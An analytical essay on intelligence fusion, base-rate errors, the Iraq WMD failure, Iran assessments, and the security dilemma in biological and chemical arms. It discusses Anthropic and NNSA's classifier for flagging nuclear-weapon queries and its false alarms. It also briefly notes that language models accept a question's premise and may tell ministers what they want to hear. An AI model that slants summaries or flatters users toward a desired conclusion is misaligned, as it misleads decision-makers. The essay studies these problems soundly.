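National intelligence agencies study many of the sites that the IAEA inspects, but they do so without the host state's permission and keep their methods and errors secret. IAEA inspectors work under agreements that the state has signed. The state knows where the cameras are, can dispute a finding, and belongs to an organisation that can ask the inspectorate to account for its methods.

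US intelligence agencies have far more data. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Why the U.S. Must Build the Ultimate Multi-Modal Foundation Model* proposes training one enormous model on everything they have collected about the Earth's surface, which includes much more than ordinary photographs. Such a model might be much better at finding an undeclared plant than anything the IAEA could afford. It could also help find missile launchers and perhaps submarines, which would have more serious consequences for deterrence. Outsiders would probably never see its false-alarm rate.

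The IAEA's statute provides for governments to pass information to the agency, and Parada and colleagues note that investigations of undeclared activities have begun that way. The agency checks such information before relying on it. In 2003 it examined documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and quickly established that they were forgeries. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, later wrote of using "google searches and common sense" to check outside information.

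Inspectors can examine a document for mistakes, but if a tip comes from a secret AI model, the agency that owns the model is unlikely to let them examine it. They would have to treat the tip as a suggestion of where to look, and then find their own evidence at the site.

Inspectors need access to nuclear facilities to monitor them. In November 2025 the IAEA's Director General called for fuller inspections in Iran, telling the agency's board that inspectors had returned and visited many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). Field verification stopped again in February 2026. Without inspectors in the country, outsiders have to rely more on satellites and secret intelligence, which give Iran little chance to answer the findings and other governments little chance to check them.

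## Combining intelligence to predict threats

Unlike inspectors, national intelligence agencies usually can't ask to enter a suspicious building, so they collect information from a distance: procurement records, scientific papers, travel, intercepted communications, informants' reports and satellite images. A single item is rarely conclusive. If a firm buys special valves, an engineer flies to a conference or a fence goes up round a warehouse, there is nearly always an ordinary explanation. Intelligence fusion means combining such items to see whether they make more sense as parts of one hidden programme than as unrelated events.

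Analysts once used card indexes to combine intelligence. Software now helps them work out which records concern the same person or firm, map the links between them, score what looks unusual and summarise the result. The basic methods are public because banks, police forces and statistical offices also use them. But intelligence agencies keep their error rates secret, so outsiders can only use hypothetical numbers to illustrate how the errors work.

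### Matching names and drawing networks

Suppose a customs database lists 10,000 buyers of industrial equipment and a company register lists 100,000 firms. That makes a billion possible pairs. If 5,000 of the buyers are in the register, only one pair in 200,000 is a true match.

The software works out how many times more often each detail agrees in two records of the same firm than in records of two different firms. Similar names might turn up in 90% of true matches and 1% of false ones, which multiplies the odds of a match by 90. The same city might turn up in 95% of true matches and 5% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 19. Because true matches are so rare, a pair that agrees on both still has less than a 1% chance of being the same firm. If the phone numbers also agree, as they might in 80% of true matches and one false pair in 10,000, the probability rises to about 99%.

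Statisticians developed this method in the 1960s. Machine learning mostly helps with judging which names are similar, which is difficult when clerks have copied them from one alphabet into another. It helps less when a detail is misleading. If the phone number belongs to a freight agent who puts it on the forms of 300 customers, the calculation will give it far too much weight.

After matching records, the software builds a network where each person, firm or address is a point and each recorded connection is a line. The network can reveal patterns that no single record shows. For example, three firms may each have bought an unremarkable number of pumps, but if they share a director, an analyst can add the orders together and ask why the director wanted so many.

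Network analysis can also bring many firms under suspicion. If every firm has links to 20 others, there could be 400 firms two steps away from a suspect and 8,000 three steps away. One false match can join two unrelated networks and put everyone in one of them a few steps from the suspects in the other. An analyst who sees only the finished diagram can't tell which line is the mistake, so the software needs to keep the record each line is based on.

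Anomaly scoring then picks out data points that differ from their peers. An importer who normally buys about ten valves a year and suddenly buys 60 is worth checking. But if a program checks 200 features of each firm, and an ordinary firm has a 1% chance of looking odd on any one, about 87% of ordinary firms will look odd on at least one. Developers therefore combine the features into one overall score with a single threshold.

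### Signs before a chemical or biological attack

The *Army Chemical Review* article from Fort Leonard Wood that described the Dugway camera test also explains how an army might use intelligence fusion for early warning. Samuels reasons that before a chemical or biological attack, the attackers have to store the weapons, protect the people who handle them and move everything into place. Someone might notice any of these steps, so commanders could learn of an attack well before it happens and perhaps prevent it.

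Before open war, when an enemy might try a covert attack that it can deny, Samuels relies on health monitoring and sequencing. Once fighting starts, he relies on several kinds of secret intelligence combined with public information. He does not say that AI combines these sources, and he gives no figures for how often the resulting warnings are right. The CSC2 software draws on ordinary military sources as well as specialised detectors.

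Handing out gas masks is weak evidence that an army plans a chemical attack, because an army that fears one does the same. Suppose commanders see masks handed out before nine in ten attacks and in three in ten periods of ordinary tension. Seeing this then triples the odds of an attack, which would raise a 1% probability to only about 3%. Moving chemical weapons out of a guarded store would be far stronger evidence, since an army that only wants to protect itself has no reason to do it.

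PNNL chemist David Wunschel told a CBRN conference that AI and autonomy can speed up the gathering, integration and prediction of data, according to PNNL's *Symposium Highlights AI-Driven Advances Reshaping Threat Readiness* (2026). The speedup is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and a faster system that relied on the masks would still rely on weak evidence.

### One illicit site in a thousand

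Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial facilities that could hide weapons work, and one of them does. A system that combines intelligence from several sources detects 95% of illicit sites and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. Most buyers would consider those figures very good.

The system will flag about 20 of the 999 innocent sites and will probably flag the illicit one, which makes about 21 in all. The chance that any particular flagged site is illicit is

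$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 999 \times 0.02} \approx 4.5\%$$

so an official who calls the system "95% accurate" and then accuses the owner of a flagged site will be wrong about 21 times out of 22.

The system is still useful because analysts can study 21 sites closely instead of 1,000, and an unflagged site has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being illicit.

If ten of the 1,000 facilities were illicit instead of one, a flagged site would have a 32% chance of being illicit. An analyst who is already convinced that a country is cheating will therefore think a flagged site is more likely to be illicit than an unconvinced analyst would.

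A second source with the same error rates, such as intercepted communications to go with procurement records, would clear nearly all the innocent sites on the list if its errors were independent of the first source's. On average, 0.4 innocent sites would remain, and the illicit site would still be on the list about 90% of the time. A site that both sources flag would have a 69% chance of being illicit, compared with 4.5% for a site flagged by the first source alone. Even a much weaker second source, which catches 70% of illicit sites and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones, would raise the chance to 25%.

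A second source adds much less if it shares the first one's mistakes. For example, both might use a company register that wrongly lists some ordinary factories as belonging to a military group. The table keeps each source's false-alarm rate at 2% and changes only how many of the false alarms have a common cause.

| Share of false flags with a common cause | Innocent sites that both sources flag | Chance that a site flagged by both is illicit |
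|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 69% |
| One in ten | 2.3 | 28% |
| Half | 10.1 | 8% |
| All | 20 | 4% |

If even one false flag in ten has a common cause, the second source adds less than half as much evidence as it seems to. An analyst who assumes the sources are independent will report 69% in every row. Testing each source separately would not reveal the problem, because each source's error rates are the same in every row.

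AI could make such overlaps more common. Two agencies may buy data from the same supplier, or use language models trained on much the same text.

### What agencies have disclosed about language models

US intelligence agencies have said little about how they use language models. One tool they have acknowledged is Osiris, which the CIA developed to write annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material and answer questions about it. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the agencies were using it. The agencies have probably greatly expanded their use of language models since then, but they have published no tests of whether the models' summaries leave out important reports or caveats.

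The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation, has been more open about its cooperation with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models. By August 2025 the two had spent more than a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Their best-documented product is a classifier designed to distinguish requests for help with a nuclear weapon from questions about reactors, medicine or policy.

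NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude for dangerous answers, then gave the company a list of warning signs that secrecy rules allowed them to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Neither side could share real data, because the government had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic reports that it caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

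These figures come from the developer, although the NNSA checked the labels. The three percentages are consistent with each other only if nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning, whereas in real use almost none are. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of test prompts at more than 300. If the number was close to 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

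The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on some of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a false-alarm rate for real use.

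In its announcement, Anthropic presents the classifier as a way to stop misuse of its own product and mentions no arrangement for sending flagged conversations to intelligence agencies. If companies passed them on, agencies would gain a new kind of evidence about who was seeking weapons knowledge, but they would also have to rule out students, novelists and worried newspaper readers. Outsiders may not learn much more about this work. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which brings together experts from the main AI companies, releases its material only after careful review, because publications on the subject could be hazardous.

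### Iraq, 2002–2003

The US assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion is probably the best-documented failure of intelligence fusion. President George W. Bush set up the Silberman-Robb Commission in 2004 to investigate. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production, though it kept some small secret laboratories, according to IBTimes UK's *US Officials Wary of Israeli Claims on Iranian Chemical Weapons*.

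In the late 1990s US analysts thought that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they concluded that it did, and that its programme was bigger than before the 1991 Gulf War. The main new evidence was a claim that Iraq had built mobile production units. It came chiefly from one Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who turned out to have made it up.

German intelligence controlled access to Curveball and passed on what he said. The US Defense Intelligence Agency turned his claims into almost 100 reports and sent them round the government. In findings that OnTheIssues reprints, the commission criticised the agency for not even trying to check whether he was reliable. It also found that analysts resisted signs of trouble because they were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported what they already believed.

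If an analyst starts with a 10% probability that the mobile units exist, and each report is twice as likely if they do, reports from ten independent witnesses, one each, would raise the probability to 99%. Ten reports from one man repeating himself would raise it to only about 18%, the same as a single report. No analyst did this calculation on paper, but the commission found that repetition in the president's daily briefings had a similar effect, giving the impression of many corroborating reports when there were few sources.

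The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Curveball also influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's story to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. The National Security Archive traces Powell's claim to CIA data that relied mainly on information obtained indirectly from Curveball.

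Analysts also shared an assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had in the early 1990s. This was reasonable at first, but it made them almost impossible to persuade otherwise. Suppose they began 90% sure, and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding evidence on each visit if a programme existed. If inspectors found nothing in five visits, the analysts' confidence should have fallen to about 22%. But if the analysts believed that Iraq could always clear a site in time, they would have expected inspectors to find nothing whether or not a programme existed, and their confidence would have stayed at 90% however many visits the inspectors made.

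Britain made a similar mistake. John Chilcot's official inquiry concluded that the government had presented its judgements about the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", as War on the Rocks notes.

### Which of these faults would AI correct?

AI could probably have helped most by tracking sources. A program that traced every claim to its origin could have shown readers that dozens of reports came from one man whom no US analyst had properly questioned. It could also have withdrawn bad reports. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another informant on the mobile units was a fabricator, but it did not recall his earlier report, and Powell's speech still drew on it. Ordinary database software could have prevented that if the agencies had given it access to their sources' identities, which they are often reluctant to share even with one another.

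The commission also found that analysts had seen more activity at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often. If a certain type of lorry is present a quarter of the time, four pictures a month will show it once on average and twelve will show it three times, even though nothing at the site has changed. A program that counted lorries would make the same mistake faster than a person. It could correct for this by dividing the count by the number of pictures, but only if someone thought to include that step.

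Shared assumptions are harder to fix. If developers had trained a classifier in 2002 on sites that analysts had labelled as suspicious, it would have reproduced the analysts' beliefs as scores. Language models also tend to accept the premise of a question. A model asked to summarise the evidence that Iraq has biological weapons may produce a well-organised case and leave out the doubts about the main witness. If it is asked to summarise a summary, it may change "could have" to "has", an error that people also made.

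The same model can argue the opposite side if asked. An agency could require an opposing argument for every major judgement, with a list of the sources on which the conclusion depends and what would follow if each were false. This would take very little effort. It would have shown how much depended on Curveball, although discovering that he was lying still required someone to question him and check his story.

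None of this deals with political pressure on the agencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had not established whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard, and so could not know whether its advice to push them harder was sound. If ministers want a particular answer, they can keep asking a language model until they get it, and unlike a human analyst, the model has no career or reputation to lose by agreeing.

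### What a state can do and what it will do

Combining intelligence works best for assessing a state's capability, meaning what it could do if it chose. Factories, stockpiles and trained people exist whether or not a leader has decided to use them, and analysts can photograph, count or overhear at least some of them. Intention is harder to assess because it depends on a decision that a few people may keep secret, later reverse or not yet have made.

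The assessments of Iran in June 2025 show the difference between being able to build a nuclear weapon and deciding to build one. On the day US aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites, an intelligence summary for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that Iran could build a weapon in three to eight months if nothing went wrong, according to CBS News' *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear*. The summary found no sign that Iran had decided to do so. President Trump said that Iran was "very close" to having a weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "irrelevant" whether Iran's supreme leader had ordered one, because the country had everything it needed.

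Capability estimates are also uncertain and easy to confuse. That same month, the US general in charge of the region testified that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade material for one simple weapon in a week. This is consistent with the estimate of three to eight months, which is for a working device rather than the material alone. But analysts can update such estimates because they rest on physical facts. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after two months of a new war, US analysts still thought Iran would need up to a year, as they had the previous summer.

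A program that predicts intentions would need examples of past decisions, and there are very few. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, over eight decades and for different reasons. With so few cases, a program can easily find patterns that are only coincidences. Suppose a researcher has good records of ten crises, five of which ended in an attack by the government, and gives a program 1,000 yes-or-no indicators that are in fact as random as coin tosses. There is about a 62% chance that at least one indicator will be present in all five attacks and absent from the other five crises. A program that relied on that indicator would fit all ten past crises but predict the next one no better than a coin toss.

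The records are also unreliable. If a warning leads a government to act and the attack never comes, nobody can be sure whether the warning was false or the response worked. A program trained on such cases may learn from wrong labels. Leaders may also mislead on purpose. US investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons status ambiguous partly to deter Iran, so some of Iraq's behaviour was meant to suggest that it was hiding weapons.

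Language models may still help analysts by collecting a leader's statements, comparing them with earlier ones and suggesting explanations the analysts have missed. But if a model puts the chance of an attack at 37%, there is no track record of similar predictions to support that figure, so an official would do better to read it as "possible".

### Officials who disagree about one assessment

In November 2026 US officials disagreed in public about a suspected Iranian plot. CNN's *US intel indicates Iran developing plans to potentially detonate a dirty bomb*, based on interviews with seven US officials, reports new intelligence that Iran was planning to attack senior members of the Trump administration in Washington with a chemical weapon or a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material). The article does not mention AI, but the dispute shows how many separate judgements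 one assessment can contain.

Two of the officials said the planning was very specific and included locations and targets. Those familiar with the intelligence nevertheless thought Iran was giving itself options, and had seen no evidence that it had decided to attack. They disagreed about whether Iran had people in place to carry out an attack, and about how far to believe intercepted Iranian claims that bomb-making materials were already in the United States. One source said Iran's capability had not grown and only its incentive had changed. The White House said there were "no credible threats to the homeland" at the time.

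These positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. A government can draw up a detailed plan it never intends to use, as most armed forces do, so the planning could be real without an imminent threat. Officials did not settle the matter later that month. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, declined to discuss the report but said that the danger from Iran to Americans had grown considerably, according to VietNamNet's *Giám đốc Tình báo Mỹ nói các mối đe dọa từ Iran*. Rubio did not think Washington faced an imminent threat, and Iran's foreign minister denied the plot.

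A related dispute concerned Israeli warnings that Iran was preparing to use chemical weapons in the region. Some US officials took them seriously, while others suspected that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to draw the United States back into large-scale fighting, according to Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons against regional adversaries* (2026), citing the New York Times. Ynet adds that Israel had made no special preparations at home. A regional official said that Israeli representatives had briefed Gulf governments without offering supporting evidence. IBTimes UK reports that sceptics in Washington compared the claims with those about Iraq in 2002. Iran denies having chemical weapons.

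CNN describes the intelligence about possible chemical attacks on US troops as separate from the intelligence about the Washington plot. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether it is also independent of the Israeli warnings. If both come from the same informant or intercepted call, officials who count them as two sources are repeating the mistake made with Curveball, a single informant whose claims appeared in almost 100 reports.

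## Why defensive programmes can lead rivals to arm

Governments have to act even when they can't tell what a rival's laboratories are for. A cautious government may prepare its own weapons just in case, and if the rival is equally cautious, both can end up with weapons that neither wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he also asked why it doesn't happen all the time. His answer helps to distinguish defensive work that should worry a rival from work that shouldn't.

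### Window bars, fleets and forts

Jervis argues that states, unlike a homeowner who puts bars on the windows to keep out burglars, often can't protect themselves without making others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid a coast, cut off trade or seize colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to British ships.

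*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* identifies two variables that make the dilemma better or worse: whether defence or attack has the advantage, and whether preparations for the two look different. Combining these variables gives four possible situations.

| | Rivals can tell defence from attack | Rivals can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | States can protect themselves without frightening anyone | Preparations look suspicious, but a modest response is enough to stay safe |
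| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives itself away | Every preparation looks like a threat, and waiting is dangerous |

Geography and technology affect both variables, so a new technology can move two states from one box to another.

Even fixed defences can cause arguments. In the early 1920s the United States refused to discuss limits on its fortifications in Hawaii, arguing that they posed no threat to Japan. In 1932 Germany claimed that French forts were offensive. The claim was self-serving but not absurd, since a state that can hold its border with fewer troops has more free to attack.

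### Why a mask reassures and a laboratory doesn't

Foreign observers can fairly easily recognise protective equipment as defensive. A gas detector can't be used as a weapon, and an observer who sees one at an airport can tell what it is for. Masks are a little more ambiguous because troops who use poison gas need them too, though an army with masks but no chemical weapons can't mount a chemical attack.

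Defensive research on biological threats is hard to tell apart from weapons research. A defensive laboratory may hold the same organisms as a weapons laboratory. To decide which threats deserve money, defenders have to ask what an enemy could make and how much harm it would do, and an attacker would start with the same questions. Both kinds of laboratory also have sealed rooms, filtered air, guards and staff who don't discuss their work.

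In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), Cross and Carus, two American specialists in the history of biological weapons, call weapons research almost indistinguishable from civilian science. They add that states have rarely kept stockpiles of biological weapons. The large programmes tended to rely on plants that could make and fill weapons when needed, so observers have no arsenal to count. They place biotechnology in what the political scientist Tristan Volpe calls a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian work look the same and civilian industry uses the technology everywhere. Inspections would therefore have to be highly intrusive and could still miss a violation.

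It is harder to say whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology. An attacker can choose the organism, the place and the day, while a defender has to prepare for many possibilities. But Jervis was writing about whether states can conquer or disarm one another, and making people ill does not achieve either. Disease works slowly and may spread back to the attacker's side. A biological attack could therefore have little military use even if it were very hard to stop.

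### Where AI for countermeasures and threat assessment falls

AI can help with most kinds of defensive work, from reading a gas detector to designing a vaccine. A rival would have more reason to worry about some of these than others.

| Defensive work | How it might help an attacker | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Gas detectors and masks | Protects troops near their own weapons | A good deal, since the equipment is visible and does one job |
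| Monitoring for outbreaks | Very little | Often the published results |
| Stockpiles of vaccines and drugs | Protects the attacker's own side | Purchases and clinical trials, but not the reason for them |
| AI that designs countermeasures | Some of the same knowledge applies to causing harm | Almost nothing |
| Assessing what an enemy could make | Shows what might work | Very little, because the work is usually secret |

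AI that designs countermeasures predicts which of many thousands of candidate molecules are likely to work, so a laboratory has to test only a few. A program trained to identify harmful molecules in order to avoid them could also be useful to an attacker. Outside observers cannot tell from a computing centre's appearance whether its users are designing countermeasures or weapons. A trained model can also be copied to another computer within hours, whereas a laboratory takes years to build.

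Some of the work still leaves traces. Cross and Carus quote a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who expects AI to help mainly at the design stage and calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point". A weapons programme would need somewhere to test its designs. A rival could look for the site, but would then have to decide whether the laboratory it found was defensive.

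AI for threat assessment is probably the most troublesome case. When analysts ask a model what a rival could build and a laboratory then checks the answer, their own state also learns how to build it. Nobody has much reason to object if analysts use AI only to summarise foreign scientific papers.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is relatively reassuring because the government has named its partners and published its aims. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the official description, the laboratory will be an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of government money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in computing, model credits, technical support and access to their most capable relevant models. The laboratory will start with early detection, vaccines and treatments. Even so, if China gave a new institute privileged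 access to its best models and announced that the purpose was vaccines, British officials would surely want to know more.

### A game between two states

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that Britain should build one. Jervis points out that the memorandum omitted the possibility that neither country would build, which strongly biased the analysis.

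A simple game reintroduces that possibility. Two states each choose restraint or arming without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the state making the choice.

| Its choice | The rival restrains itself | The rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Arming | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither is an aggressor. Jervis uses the same ranking, which he takes from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing.

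Write $p$ for the probability that the rival will restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice if

$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ has to be above two thirds. A state that trusts its rival and is right gains 1 (it gets 4 instead of 3). If it trusts the rival and is wrong, it loses 2 (it gets 0 instead of 2). Trust therefore has to be at least twice as likely to be right as wrong. A state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint will still arm, because restraint is worth 2.4 on average and arming is worth 2.6.

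The 0 in the table matters a great deal. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides could have agreed on the odds of a Soviet bomb and still disagreed about whether to start the programme.

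### What secrecy does to trust

Imagine that one state starts out 80% confident that its rival is restraining itself, which is comfortably above two thirds. It then discovers that the rival has a secret biological laboratory. Perhaps 40% of restrained states have one, because publishing the gaps in their defences would help an attacker, and 90% of arming states do. The new probability of restraint is

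$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = 64\%$$

so the state now arms. Had it been able to establish that no secret laboratory existed, its confidence would have risen to 96%. The laboratory might be entirely defensive, and most of the time in this example it is.

The rival knows that its own laboratory is harmless. But if it learns how the discovery looked to the other state, it will expect that state to arm, and its own best choice will then be to arm as well. Both states get 2, although each would have preferred mutual restraint, which gives them 4. Jervis makes the same point about the hunters. A hunter who voices his suspicions makes the others more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

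Leaders also can't bind their successors. A laboratory may last for forty years, so even a rival that trusts today's government has to consider who might run the laboratory later.

AI used in intelligence can lower trust even without secrecy. A program that wrongly flags an ordinary vaccine plant reduces $p$ just as a real discovery would, at least until someone checks the flag.

### Moscow's beliefs after 1972

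The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but many people in the Soviet programme did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had assumed the Americans were cheating until he toured former US weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing.

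Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, has argued that Washington made this worse by using double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing American programme. How much the reports mattered is uncertain, partly because the relevant Soviet archives are still closed.

In terms of the game, Moscow seems to have put the chance of American restraint very low, and it was wrong. That fits Jervis's account well, but fear of the United States can't easily explain the size of the response. Cross and Carus describe a programme that lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people, and they note that there is little evidence of any Soviet doctrine for using the weapons in battle. An organisation that large also had its own reasons to keep believing in an American threat.

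The United States didn't respond to the Soviet programme, so there was no arms race. US intelligence grossly underestimated the programme as the Cold War neared its end, and a former head of the National Intelligence Council called this the agencies' worst failure of the Cold War, according to Cross and Carus. An arms race requires each side to notice what the other is doing. Secrecy can make a state start a programme out of fear, but it can also keep a rival from responding.

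### The American projects disclosed in 2001

In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret US projects to assess biological threats. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, without live agent. The Pentagon had built a small production plant from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether a terrorist or a hostile state could do so unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a modified organism that Russian scientists had described.

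US officials said that all three were defensive and therefore legal. Critics answered that the BWC lets states hold organisms for protective purposes but makes no such exception for weapons or for equipment designed to deliver them, so the bomblet was at least questionable. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its yearly declarations to other members. In July it had also rejected a draft agreement on verification.

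The projects had sensible aims, such as learning how a foreign weapon behaves or whether a small plant would attract attention. But if US analysts had found Russia secretly copying an American bomblet, running a small plant and recreating a modified organism, they would almost certainly have reported a weapons programme. Every observation would have been correct, so better sensors would not have prevented the false alarm.

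No public evidence shows that any state began a weapons programme because of the disclosures, but they gave later accusers real facts to cite.

### Russia's accusations about Ukraine in 2022

In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The US government had openly funded some of these laboratories through a programme that it set up after the Soviet collapse to secure dangerous materials and later used to support disease surveillance. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

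Russia then took its case to the other members of the BWC, who reached no agreement. In November 2022 the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia never substantiated the claims.

The case is a useful test because, if anything reduces trust, a public accusation from a major power should. Cross and Carus, who describe a decade of such Russian disinformation, find no evidence that it has led any country to develop biological weapons. World opinion, apart from the Russian public and Russia's allies, seems to have rejected the claims. Governments with their own intelligence agencies probably don't revise their estimates much because of a speech, especially when the speaker is trying to justify an invasion.

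Accusations against a rival can also help a government justify its own programme at home. According to Cross and Carus, the United States used poorly sourced reports of German weapons to justify the programme it began in the 1940s, but those reports were not what drove it.

### Does better science make states want these weapons?

Some analysts expect AI and biotechnology to make biological weapons easier to build and more effective, which would tempt some states to acquire them and frighten others into following. Cross and Carus call this technological determinism, the belief that states adopt a technology because it exists. They argue that military usefulness has mattered most in states' past decisions, and that bureaucracy has mattered more than people tend to realise.

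Cross and Carus count only about two dozen states that have had biological weapons programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. Britain, France and the United States gave them up and relied on nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus think the weapons' lack of usefulness explains this record better than moral disapproval does, since states readily ban weapons they don't much want.

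Bureaucratic causes included pressure from influential scientists, such as Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, who urged their governments to start programmes. Such advocates usually had only vague ideas of what the weapons would be for, and in some cases the search for a military purpose began only after the programme did.

This argument implies that the game's payoff of 0 for an unarmed state facing an armed rival is too low. If biological weapons are nearly useless, a state without them loses little when its rival has them, particularly if it can retaliate in other ways. If the payoff is 2 instead, restraint is at least as good as arming, however much the state distrusts its rival. The security dilemma then disappears, even though neither state can see into the other's laboratories.

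This is persuasive about large battlefield weapons, and Cross and Carus conclude that an arms race is "highly unlikely". But some of their evidence suggests otherwise. They write that the Allied programmes of the Second World War were meant as retaliation for feared German use, and that the Allies had overestimated what Germany could do. That looks very much like a security dilemma that began with false intelligence.

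They also rely on there being no known case of a state starting a programme in response to another's. But they acknowledge that intelligence methods largely can't detect small covert programmes, so such a case could easily exist without anyone knowing. They also claim that the number of suspected programmes is at an "all-time low", but the figures show only that it is low by the standards of the past century. They cite the US government's 2025 judgement that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, that Iran still intends to do the research, and that some Chinese activities raise concerns.

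AI matters to this argument mainly if it changes what the weapons can do, because lowering the cost of a useless weapon does not make it useful. If AI helped make a biological weapon more predictable or more selective, the historical record would be a poorer guide. Cross and Carus already expect states to be interested in assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, which demand far less of a weapon than battlefield use does. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, ask whether the Pentagon is still preparing for biological warfare as though it were 1970, with an enemy openly spraying traditional agents over wide areas.

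CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contrasts Cross and Carus with Robert Kadlec, a former senior US health official who is more worried (CGSR, 2026). Kadlec wants governments to treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and opaque state-linked research as a security problem as well as a medical or scientific one. Even if his advice is sound, it could worsen the dilemma, since a state that treats every foreign laboratory as a threat will see many threats. Participants in a 2026 CGSR workshop thought that state programmes still posed dangers, but saw more uncertainty about those dangers than they had two years earlier.

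Hersman and colleagues based RAND's April 2026 paper on AI and CBRN defence on five workshops with experts in AI safety and in CBRN deterrence. They note that AI can improve detection, decisions and crisis response but can also make more sophisticated or destabilising weapons possible, and that this complicates the usual ideas about offence and defence, arms races and stability. They want more work on assessing risks, managing crises and deterring attacks, particularly given the competition between the United States and China. The paper is an agenda for research on open questions, so it can't be evidence that an arms race has begun.

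*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from a second RAND project, reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and several states and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Because the race was part of the script, the exercises can show how officials might cope with one, but not how likely it is.

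### What governments say they are building

Official statements are a limited source, since no government would announce a weapons programme. They do show which threats officials consider worth mentioning.

| | What it says it is building | Main reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI across its armed forces, better disease surveillance, faster vaccines and drugs | Hostile states, pandemics, competition with China |
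| China | A national biosecurity system under a law in force since 2021 | Epidemics, laboratory safety, foreign biological threats |
| Russia | Disease-control centres and high-containment laboratories | Epidemics, alleged US biological work near its borders |
| United Kingdom | New defence, animal-health and AI laboratories | Ageing buildings, disease, hostile states, changes in AI |
| European Union | Medical stockpiles, a health-emergency authority, shared detection equipment | COVID-19, Russia's war in Ukraine |

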